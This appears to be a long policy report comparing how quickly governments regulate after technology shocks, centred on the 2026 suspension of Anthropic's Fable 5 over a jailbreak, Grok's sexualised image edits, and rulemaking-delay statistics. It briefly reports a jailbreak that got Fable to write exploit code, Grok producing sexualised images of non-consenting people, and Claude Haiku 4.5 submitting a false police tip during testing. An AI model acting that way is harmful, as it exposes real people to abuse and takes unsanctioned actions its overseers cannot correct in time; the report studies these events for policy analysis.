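In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks without human help. Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release to the public. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave Mythos to 12 US technology and financial firms so that they could fix their own systems before hackers found the same flaws.

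President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the NSA would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models qualified. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. The order states that its section on testing does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

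### Three days from release to withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners. It released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block anything that looks like hacking.

That week researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. The government heard about it on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. Herrera and Nolan report that the officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. US government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement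 on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

On Friday 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had to switch both models off for everyone. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rang Lutnick to point this out, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The programmer Willison (2026), who had been sending Fable a test message about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

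Counting from the release, detection took two days and the response took one more. But officials had been worried for longer. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of 111 that could use the earlier Mythos model, and officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, so part of the government already wanted the controls when Jassy called. Counting from the announcement of Mythos in April, the controls took six to ten weeks.

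### An export control on a chatbot

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department require a single company, effective immediately, to get a licence before exporting something. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and that the letters avoid the delay of public notice and comment. TSA's emergency directives after the Colonial attack avoided the same delay.

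The letter cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick applied the licence requirement to foreigners from every country, which Mayer Brown calls "without precedent".

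Using a model over the internet probably does not count as an export. US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable receives only its answers, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on Anthropic's servers. The Commerce Department published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

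The department could reply that a rival can train a copy of a model on enough of its answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The export rules don't count giving a foreigner a compiled program as a release of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the program.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued over the export controls on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government lifted the controls so quickly that no court ruled on its power to impose them, so it can use that power again.

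### What changed in 19 days

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became publicly available again the next day, 19 days after the letter.

The technical change was small. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks, more than 99 percent of the time, the technique Amazon had found. The classifier also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. A US official told Axios that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, had rejected Anthropic's first fixes as not good enough. But Anthropic reports that the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards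 and found them "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still miss a particular technique.

Anthropic's promises will matter for longer than the classifier. According to DW, Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting the controls that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic separately offered government testers earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. The government had begun June with a voluntary programme for the whole industry, and by the end of the month it had conditions on one company, backed by the threat of renewed restrictions.

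### Arguments over the withdrawal

David Sacks, the White House's former lead official on AI, said the jailbreak could turn Fable into a cyber weapon and that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or pull the model. White House officials called the controls a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic replied that Amazon's researchers had only got Fable to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight that Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, a security executive who was shown Amazon's report by Anthropic, told Axios the government's response seemed "way out of line" with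 it. If Anthropic's tests were sound, switching Fable off deprived attackers of very little.

The case for acting anyway rests on what officials could know that Friday. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless describes a sweeping suspension as the conservative choice, because it stops the possible export first and leaves the technical argument for later. A mistaken withdrawal left users without access for less than three weeks, whereas nobody could have taken back a serious attack tool once a foreign intelligence service had it. This is a good argument for a short pause if officials then test the claim and are willing to reverse themselves, as they did. It also depends on the company keeping the weights on its own servers, because the letter would have achieved almost nothing if people had been able to download Fable.

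The argument is less able to explain why the government singled out one company. If the danger was that a model could find flaws and demonstrate an attack, the same precaution should have applied to GPT-5.5, yet an administration official told Axios that they did not regard other models as national security threats. The government was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. This does not prove that the motive was political, but the suspicion would have been easier to answer if the government had published criteria.

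### Licensing without a statute

R Street, a free-market think tank, calls the directive "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed". Strictly, the directive doesn't conflict with the order, because the disclaimer limits only what the order's section on testing authorises, and Lutnick relied on a separate statute.

In practice, though, the government now decides when some models come out. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it was releasing GPT-5.6 only to customers vetted by the government, according to RANE (2026). The government had requested this rather than ordered it, and OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes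 the result as effectively involuntary licensing.

A licensing law would set out what a company has to show, who decides and how to appeal. The voluntary framework might have answered some of those questions, but the administration has kept it secret. Spencer Fane notes that the 1 August deadline passed without a publicly confirmed text. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised the framework in August. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the public did not know which models it covered.

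Anthropic said in its statement of 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process based on technical facts, so it does not object to licensing as such. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set the standards and the procedure.

Congress had not passed a law by 4 December, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before every release of an advanced model, much as the administration already does informally. Meanwhile, the White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has acted without a statute, giving developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

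### Grok and the undressed photographs

The other quick response of 2026 concerned a harm that anyone on social media could see. On 29 December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X began letting users edit any posted picture with one click using Grok, the chatbot built by his company xAI. Users told Grok to put women, and sometimes children, into bikinis or transparent clothes, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The group did not check how many of the images showed real people who had not consented, so the total overstates the number that did.

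Governments began to act within days. On 2 January, India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to deal with the images, mainly restating duties X already had. On 8 January, day 10, the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok. The order was legally binding but didn't directly protect anyone. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. X had just limited image requests on the network to paying users, and on 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes.

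Malaysia lifted its block on the Grok chatbot after 12 days and Indonesia after 22, once X had promised better safeguards. These promises were only partly effective. In mid-January, Reuters reporters asked Grok to sexualise photographs of colleagues and told it that the colleagues had not agreed. It complied with 45 of 55 requests, and two weeks later with 29 of 43.

Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January under the Digital Services Act. Neither investigation had led to a decision by the end of March. The British act does not cover every chatbot, so Ofcom could not investigate xAI over images that people made in the separate Grok app.

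In England and Wales it was already a crime to share a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, but not to make one. Parliament had passed a law against making them in June 2025, but ministers had not brought it into force. On the day Ofcom opened its investigation, they promised to do so, and the offence took effect on 6 February 2026, 39 days after X introduced the editing button. Counting from the button's introduction makes every response described here look faster than it was. The news site 404 Media had reported in May 2025 that Grok would undress women in photographs on request, about eight months before the first block.

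### Warnings in the autumn of 2026

In both of those cases officials heard of the problem within days. They took longer to warn the public when attackers began using AI more heavily that autumn. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop. The warning came 55 to 84 days after the rise began, depending on the start date in September. Newsweek reported an FBI warning on 5 December about attacks on critical infrastructure that had been going on since at least October, a lag of 35 days or more.

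These figures measure the delay before a public warning. Either agency may have known earlier and told companies privately. Both delays are much shorter than the 466 days for SolarWinds, but hundreds of noisy attacks are easier to notice than one careful intruder. The British centre said the methods were familiar and that good security practice would stop nearly all of them. An earlier warning could therefore have helped immediately, without any new rule.

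A false tip to the Philadelphia police shows how detecting an AI's actions can depend on the company that developed it. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the tip through a police website about unsolved murders. The police could not have known that an AI had written it. The tip did no harm because the website's system marked it as spam. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October in a report on unintended actions by its models during testing and internal use. It also cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

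The latest warning came in early December, when new findings disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the NSA to urge "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards, according to Hashim and colleagues.

### Have governments become faster?

The Commerce Department responded in three days, compared with 20 for TSA after the Colonial attack and 35 for the SEC after the flash crash. CISA was faster still, responding to the SolarWinds breach on the day it became public. All four bodies already had the power they used, or believed they did. The Commerce Department's statute dates from 2018, so the main change in 2026 was that officials were willing to apply it to an AI model.

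These cases give no evidence that lasting rules now come sooner. Congress has passed no law on frontier models, and the British offence was quick only because Parliament had passed it six months before the scandal. The fast measures were also brief. The export controls lasted 18 days and the Asian blocks no more than 22. Officials can issue such orders quickly partly because they can withdraw them just as quickly. Once an order is withdrawn, any remaining protection depends on what the company has promised.

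### The four dates

Intervals for the June intervention start at the release of Fable 5, and those for Grok start at the launch of one-click editing.

| Date | Fable 5 and Mythos 5: United States | Grok images: several countries |
|---|---|---|
| The event | 9 June 2026 | 29 December 2025 |
| First binding act | 12 June 2026, Commerce Department requires a licence: 3 days (lifted 30 June) | 8 January 2026, European Commission orders X to keep documents: 10 days (Indonesia's block, 10 January: 12 days, lifted 1 February) |
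| Permanent rule | Open: three proposals in Congress on 4 December 2026: more than 178 days | June 2025, UK Parliament makes creating such images an offence: about minus 6 months |
| Rule in operation | Open: more than 178 days | 6 February 2026, the UK offence takes effect: 39 days |

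## What larger samples of rules and AI events show

The shocks examined so far are famous, and the responses to them may have been unusually fast or slow. Larger samples give a base rate for comparison. The best samples come from the United States, where legal scholars have argued for decades about whether federal agencies can still write rules at a reasonable speed.

### Twelve months from proposal to rule

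Many of these scholars believe in "ossification", the claim that courts, Congress and the White House have imposed so many requirements on rulemaking that agencies either take far too long to make rules or give up. Their evidence was mostly stories about individual rules. They often cited the Food and Drug Administration, which took ten years to decide whether peanut butter must be about 90 percent peanuts.

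Jason and Susan Yackee of the University of Wisconsin studied all 14,495 non-routine rules that federal agencies began between 1988 and 2006. They estimated that agencies finish most rules "well within 2 years", according to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness*. The Regulatory Review also reports that, in a separate book chapter, they calculated a median of 12 months from proposal to final rule and a mean of 18. The mean is higher because about a tenth of rules take more than three years.

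The median was 10 months in 1987 and stayed between 9 and 13 months for the next twenty years. This is evidence against Marchant's claim that agencies have become slower, at least for this stage of their work. But even if agencies keep taking 12 months, the technology will change more in that time if it keeps accelerating.

Rulemaking times vary far more between agencies than from year to year. The median was three months at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which forecasts the weather and manages fisheries, and 24 months at the Food and Drug Administration. An agency's own record is therefore a better guide to how long its next rule will take than the figure for the whole government.

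The Yackees also found that White House review, a supposed cause of ossification, was associated with faster completion for most rules and with delay only for the minority that had already taken about 21 months. They suspect that agencies pay more attention to rules they know the White House will read. Potter analysed more than 11,000 rules in *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay* and argues that agencies deliberately rush rules when the politics are favourable and delay them when they are not. If so, the 12-month median partly reflects how long agencies wanted to take, and they could go faster in an emergency.

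### The years before a proposal

The law professor Richard Pierce rejected the Yackees' optimism in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012). He was responding to another of their studies, *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), which covers 2,718 rules that the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990. The department issued most of these rules within a year of proposing them.

Pierce objects that the Yackees start counting too late. Courts can strike down a final rule that the proposal did not foreshadow, so an agency may spend years getting a proposal close to its final form before publishing it. He cites a study of 90 Environmental Protection Agency rulemakings that took an average of four years before the proposal and 1.5 years after it. At that ratio, a rule completed two years after its proposal would take about 7.3 years in total. Pierce concludes that most of the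 Interior Department's rules probably took six to eight years.

That conclusion goes too far. The 90 rulemakings set limits on toxic air pollution, which probably takes much more preparation than a typical Interior Department rule, yet they averaged only 5.5 years in total. Most of the Interior rules needed no more than one year after the proposal, so the same ratio would put their total at 3.7 years or less.

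Pierce is right about the missing time before a proposal, though, and that time varies widely. The SEC proposed its trading-record rule 20 days after the flash crash. After the Colonial attack, TSA took 42 months to propose its pipeline rule and CISA took 34 months to propose its reporting rule. Counting from the proposal would leave out more than half of the wait so far for each of these cybersecurity rules.

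CISA has also been slow since its proposal. The Yackees found that agencies finish about three quarters of White House-reviewed rules in less than 30 months. Pierce (2014) suggests judging agencies by the deadlines Congress sets, which he says they rarely meet. By that standard, CISA's missed October 2025 deadline is normal.

### Important rules, and workplace safety

Pierce also objects that thousands of routine rules hide the few important ones. He estimates that about a hundred rules a year are "economically significant," meaning that each has an annual effect on the economy of at least $100 million. A rule that restrained the largest AI companies would probably be one of them. Pierce acknowledged that no one had systematically studied a large sample of economically significant rules.

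Two groups with opposite politics have since measured how long rules take. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that thinks agencies can regulate too easily, examined 361 major rules issued between 2005 and 2014. The median rule took 401 days to go from its first listing in the Unified Agenda, the government's twice-yearly list of planned rules, to final publication. Agencies finished 167 rules in under a year, but 40 took more than five years, including six that took more than ten.

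*Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016), from Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stronger regulation, uses more than 20 years of data from the same list. It reports that economically significant rules took an average of 2.4 years, rising to 3.4 years for those completed in 2015 and 3.8 for those completed in the first half of 2016.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Cato reports a median and Public Citizen reports a mean, which a few very slow rules can raise a lot. Public Citizen also grouped rules by the year agencies finished them, so the rise in 2015 and 2016 may partly reflect agencies clearing out old projects, as they are likely to do at the end of a presidency. For example, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, had recently finished a rule on silica dust after more than 19 years.

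OSHA is the extreme case. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 took between 15 months and 19 years, with an average of more than seven years. Experts and officials blamed growing procedural requirements, changing priorities and demanding judges. OSHA can also issue temporary emergency standards, similar to TSA's directives, but as of 2012 it had not done so since 1983 because it had found the evidence the law requires too hard to gather.

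OSHA's record shows how slow rulemaking can be when an industry resists and the courts expect detailed proof, but seven years would be a poor forecast for most agencies.

The Cato, Public Citizen and GAO figures cover only rules that agencies finished. All three samples would exclude an abandoned proposal, such as the Commerce Department's plan for quarterly reports from AI developers, so their averages measure only how long completed rules take.

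### European Union laws

Most EU laws go through the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission proposes a text, and the European Parliament and the Council must agree on it in up to three rounds, called readings. In the 2019–2024 parliamentary term, laws agreed at first reading took 17 months on average and those agreed at second reading took 39, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024). The same service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025) gives the share agreed at first reading as 86 percent, which makes the overall average about 20 months.

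The AI Act was a first-reading agreement, but it took 37 months from proposal to signature, more than twice the average for first-reading agreements. The regulation on terrorist content, which the EU finished after the Christchurch attack, went to a second reading and took 31 months. Both took longer than the overall average, which includes a growing number of laws that passed without three-way negotiation between the institutions. For a disputed law on a new technology, about three years from the proposal seems more realistic than 20 months. These figures exclude the time before the proposal.

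| Sample | What the time covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US federal rules (Yackee and Yackee) | Proposal to final rule | Median 12 months, mean 18 months |
| 361 major US rules, 2005–2014 (Cato Institute) | First official listing to final rule | Median 13 months |
| Economically significant US rules (Public Citizen) | Time to complete the rule | Mean 2.4 years |
| US workplace-safety standards, 1981–2010 (GAO) | Development and issue of the standard | Mean over 7 years |
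| EU laws, 2019–2024 (European Parliamentary Research Service) | Completed legislative procedure | Mean 17 months at first reading, 39 at second |

Averages come out too low when slower cases are still unfinished. Four and a half years into the same term, an earlier count by the European Parliamentary Research Service put the averages at 15 and 37 months. Both rose by two months before the term ended, as slower laws were completed. The distortion is much larger in data on AI, where most cases are still open.

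### The Governance Lag Index

Failure-First, a research project that tests how AI systems and robots fail, has tried to measure how long governments take to deal with known AI problems. Its Governance Lag Index records four dates for each event: when someone first documented the problem in public, when a non-binding framework first acknowledged it, when a legislature passed a binding law, and when an authority could enforce that law. *Quantifying the Governance Lag* (Wedd, 2026) defines the index as the sum of the three gaps between these dates, which equals the time from public documentation to an enforceable law.

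Failure-First (2026) collected 90 events, 9 of which had reached enforcement. Their median time to enforcement was 2,032 days, or about 5.6 years. The fastest case took 65 days and ended in a recall of Waymo's driverless cars after a near miss with a school bus. The slowest took 3,008 days and concerned racial bias in COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

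Failure-First's *State of AI Safety Q1 2026* (2026) reports that by 25 March 2026 the index had grown to 154 events, 14 of them with a complete set of dates. The median had fallen to 1,310 days and the minimum to 22. The median dropped by about two years because the index gained a handful of completed cases, not because regulators became faster, so neither median is a reliable estimate.

The index is unstable partly because it mixes different kinds of event. The 22-day case began when a Cruise driverless car dragged a pedestrian, and a regulator already had power over cars. Another entry, on adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool a computer), is counted from a 2013 research paper. Failure-First concludes that governments respond quickly to visible harm and slowly to research findings. That is plausible, but the start dates exaggerate the difference, because the count for an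 accident begins when someone is hurt, while the count for a research finding may begin years before anyone is.

The open events also overlap. In the 90-event version, 63 of the 69 events relevant to robots and other machines had no enforcement date. Several are variants of attacks on the same kind of AI model, and one law on robot safety might cover them all. If so, listing them separately counts one missing law as dozens of failures.

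Failure-First also sets a strict test for some entries. It treats prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, as open because no authority has enforcement powers "specifically targeting" it. But laws seldom name a technique, and a general duty to keep AI systems secure could cover prompt injection without mentioning it. The cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act may do this once it applies.

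Some of the coding is wrong or inconsistent:

- The Failure-First post on the 133-event version gives 3,362 days as the longest completed lag, for adversarial examples. The count ends with guidance from NIST that nobody has to obey.
- The same post gives prompt injection, at 1,421 days, as the only case with a full set of dates, although enforcement was still pending. In the first version, which had ten events, Failure-First used the same 1,421 days for the time to a mere guideline.
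- The 133-event post dates the start of the EU's bans on certain AI practices to February 2026. They have applied since February 2025, as the 90-event version correctly records.

With so few completed cases, errors like these can move the median by months. In its ten-event version, Failure-First called for at least 30 events with fully compiled dates before the next substantive analysis, but the 154-event version has only 14.

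### Comparing AI with aircraft and medicines

Failure-First compares its 67-month median for AI with "typical regulatory response times" of 12 to 36 months for a new type of aircraft, 24 to 48 months for a nuclear reactor design, and 36 to 84 months for a new class of drug. It concludes that even drug regulation moves faster than AI governance.

The figures for other industries aren't comparable to the AI figure because they measure how long regulators take to approve a product. A company can't sell a new aircraft until it is approved, so a slow regulator delays sales but doesn't put passengers at risk. The AI figure is counted from when someone documents a problem, often in a product already on sale, so people remain at risk while the regulator responds.

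Wedd's working paper, from the same project, makes a fairer comparison by measuring each response from a failure. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX about 4.5 months after its first fatal crash, and enforcement took about 4 months after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. But the law that followed concerns about the painkiller Vioxx took about seven years, and an important US banking rule came into effect 82 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. By these figures, regulation is slower for AI than for aviation and nuclear power but faster than for medicines and finance, which reverses part of Failure-First's conclusion. However, the paper uses only one famous case per industry, and it compares a temporary order to ground an aircraft with a permanent banking rule.

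### Estimating a median when most cases are open

The index's median of 2,032 days is based on only nine completed cases, because the other 81 of its 90 events are censored. Failure-First concedes in *Every Industry Has Done This* that for AI "the endpoint hasn't arrived yet". The nine cases are also unusual. At least five must involve problems documented by about September 2020, since no later problem could have had a lag of 2,032 days by March 2026, and four of the nine concern driverless cars. They are therefore weak evidence of how long a government will take to deal with a problem in a modern chatbot.

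The 81 open events also do not prove that governments will never act, although Failure-First comes close to treating them as proof when it calls them "no governance". Some of the problems had been public for only a year or two, and a case still open after one year is much weaker evidence of a long delay than one still open after ten.

Survival analysis accounts for this difference. Medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. In an invented example of ten shocks, four led to a binding rule, after 6, 18, 30 and 48 months. The other six still had no rule when observation ended, at 12 months for three of them and at 24, 36 and 60 months for the other three.

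The median response time in the four completed cases is 24 months. The standard correction for incomplete cases, the Kaplan–Meier method, goes through the response times in order. At each one, it multiplies a running product by the share of cases still under observation that did not get a rule at that point.

| Months after the shock | Cases still open and under observation | Rules adopted | Calculation | Estimated share still without a rule |
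|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 18 | 6 | 1 | 90% × 5/6 | 75% |
| 30 | 4 | 1 | 75% × 3/4 | 56% |
| 48 | 2 | 1 | 56% × 1/2 | 28% |

Only six cases remain at 18 months, because one has its rule and observation of three others ended at 12 months. Those three count in the first row, where they are known to have had no rule, but not in later rows. The estimated share of cases without a rule first falls below half at 48 months, which is therefore the corrected median and is twice the median of the completed cases.

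The last step rests on only two cases, so the estimate is rough. The method also assumes that cases observed for a short time have the same prospects of regulation as those observed for longer. That is doubtful for AI, because the newest problems may be harder to regulate and one statute can close many cases on the same day. Still, the calculation would clearly improve on the index's headline figure. It would need the observation time for every open event as well as the nine completed lags.

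### Six AI capabilities in four jurisdictions

A narrower online essay from 2026 covers six AI milestones, including ChatGPT, GPT-4, driverless cars and AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. For each milestone, it tracks the first official recognition and the first binding rule in the United States, the EU, Britain and China, which gives 24 combinations of milestone and jurisdiction. It treats those without a binding rule at the end of 2025 as censored.

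The essay gives two medians for China. The median time from announcement to binding rule is 10.2 months when each milestone is counted separately. The other median, 31 months, comes from a "collapsed milestone analysis", which probably merges milestones covered by the same rules.

Merging makes a large difference because one rule can count as several responses. The essay puts China's response at 8.5 months for ChatGPT and 5.0 months for GPT-4, but both intervals end with the same measures, which took effect in August 2023. The GPT-4 interval is shorter only because the model came out later, when the regulator was already working on chatbots. Counting both intervals credits China twice for one rule, so the 31 months may be the better estimate of how long a new *kind* of AI goes unregulated there.

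The essay's median for the EU is between 32.1 and 62.2 months. The lower figure matches the 976 days from ChatGPT's release to the date the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The upper figure matches the time to that same date from May 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3, an earlier model. If the figures were calculated from these dates, the 30-month gap between them reflects the choice of start date, not uncertainty about when the EU acted. In the collapsed analysis, the lower bound for the EU is about 62 months.

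The essay gives no median lag for the United States or Britain because too few milestones had led to a binding rule there by the end of 2025. An average of the few that had would be more misleading than no figure. Driverless cars led to a binding rule after 9.5 months in China and 24 months in the United States, while AlphaFold 2 had not led to one anywhere. The essay counts the lack of a rule as a lag, though it is unclear whether a tool for predicting protein shapes needed its own rule.

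The essay describes AI regulation as fast by historical standards, noting that the United States passed its first federal aviation law 23 years after the first powered flight. Failure-First concludes nearly the opposite, that AI governance is slower than governance in other industries. Much of the disagreement comes from the dates they use. The essay starts counting at the first flight for aviation, but for chatbots it starts with a product that millions of people were soon using. A comparable count for aviation would start with the first airlines.

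### AI bills in Congress

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), from MIT FutureTech and elsewhere, measured part of the delay in Congress. They analysed 684 proposed and enacted federal documents on AI, and report that several enacted measures took more than a year from proposal to enactment, including one that took 664 days. They worry that such delays leave laws out of date, since OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5.

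The 664-day measure is a section of a flood forecasting bill. It sets up research fellowships at the National Weather Service and lists AI as a possible topic. The next slowest examples from Hung and colleagues are a training programme for government buyers, at 445 days, and a law on human trafficking, at 435. None of the three responded to a sudden AI danger or restricts what an AI developer may release, so they show how long ordinary bills can wait, not how long Congress would need in a crisis.

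The measure also cannot show a delay of much more than 730 days for any enacted bill, because bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress and the count restarts when sponsors reintroduce them. If Congress passed a version of the Kids Online Safety Act introduced in 2025, for example, the measure would leave out the first three years of its supporters' efforts.

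## What made some responses fast and others slow

The cases so far contain 20 responses to 12 shocks, because several governments sometimes responded to the same shock, and some responded in more than one way. The first binding act in each response came between 3 days and almost 6 years after the start date.

### The cases side by side

Each entry gives the date of a step and the number of days since the shock. Figures marked "open" are minimums.

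| Response | The event | First binding act | Permanent rule | Rule in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash: trading pauses and price bands | 6 May 2010 | 10 June 2010: 35 | April 2019: about 3,260 | April 2019: about 3,260 |
| Flash crash: audit trail | 6 May 2010 | 11 July 2012: 797 | 11 July 2012: 797 | 31 May 2024: 5,139 |
| Colonial: pipeline security | 7 May 2021 | 27 May 2021: 20 | Open, 26 June 2026: over 1,876 | Open: over 1,876 |
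| Colonial: incident reporting | 7 May 2021 | 15 March 2022: 312 | 15 March 2022: 312 | Open, 10 November 2026: over 2,013 |
| Mephedrone: Britain | 7 March 2008 | 12 April 2010: 766 | 12 April 2010: 766 | 16 April 2010: 770 |
| Mephedrone: EU | 7 March 2008 | 2 December 2010: 1,000 | 2 December 2010: 1,000 | 2 December 2011: 1,365 |
| Fentanyl-related substances: US | 17 July 2015 | 6 February 2018: 935 | 16 July 2025: 3,652 | 16 July 2025: 3,652 |
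| Christchurch: Australia | 15 March 2019 | 5 April 2019: 21 | 5 April 2019: 21 | 6 April 2019: 22 |
| Christchurch: EU | 15 March 2019 | 29 April 2021: 776 | 29 April 2021: 776 | 7 June 2022: 1,180 |
| Harm to children: UK | 21 November 2017 | 26 October 2023: 2,165 | 26 October 2023: 2,165 | 25 July 2025: 2,803 |
| Harm to children: Australia | 14 September 2021 | 10 December 2024: 1,183 | 10 December 2024: 1,183 | 10 December 2025: 1,548 |
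| Harm to children: US | 14 September 2021 | Open, 5 August 2026: over 1,786 | Open: over 1,786 | Open: over 1,786 |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | 5 September 2013 | 24 June 2015: 657 | 24 June 2015: 657 | 24 June 2015: 657 |
| SHA-1 | 15 February 2005 | 15 March 2006: 393 | January 2011: about 2,160 | 1 January 2014: 3,242 |
| ChatGPT: Italy | 30 November 2022 | 30 March 2023: 120 | None needed | Existing law |
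| ChatGPT: China | 30 November 2022 | 10 July 2023: 222 | 10 July 2023: 222 | 15 August 2023: 258 |
| ChatGPT: US | 30 November 2022 | 30 October 2023: 334 | Open, 20 January 2025: over 782 | Open: over 782 |
| ChatGPT: EU | 30 November 2022 | 13 June 2024: 561 | 13 June 2024: 561 | 2 August 2025: 976 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5: US | 9 June 2026 | 12 June 2026: 3 | Open, 4 December 2026: over 178 | Open: over 178 |
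| Grok images: several countries | 29 December 2025 | 8 January 2026: 10 | June 2025: about −190 | 6 February 2026: 39 |

The first binding act came between 3 and 2,165 days after the shock, with a median of 477 days, or about 16 months. Permanent rules came as early as about 190 days before the shock, for the British deepfake law, and as late as 3,652 days after it. Four cases still have no permanent rules, but the median lies between 782 and 1,000 days however long they take. Rules came into operation 22 to 5,139 days after the shock. Five cases have not reached that stage, and the median is at least 1,365 days, or almost 45 months.

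These medians describe only this list of chosen cases. For an ordinary rule, the larger samples are a better guide.

Some of the time recorded in the table passed between a rule's adoption and its operation. Bans often applied within days of adoption, with mephedrone in Britain taking four days and violent videos in Australia taking one. Rules took much longer when somebody had to build or write something first. Britain's child-protection duties took 638 days and the audit trail took 4,342. Incident reporting is still not in operation more than 1,701 days after adoption.

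### Five explanations

Existing legal authority is the best-supported explanation for fast responses. In 13 of the 20 cases, officials first acted under a power they already held or believed they held, and the median response time was 334 days. In the seven that needed a new law, the median was 776 days. TSA's pipeline directive, issued on day 20, fits this pattern. Australia's law on violent videos doesn't, since Parliament wrote and passed it in 21 days. The SEC's audit trail also fits poorly, because the SEC already had authority over the exchanges but took 797 days, compared with 35 for the trading pauses after the same crash. TSA's record also shows that authority alone doesn't make officials act, since the agency had left its power over pipelines unused for 14 years.

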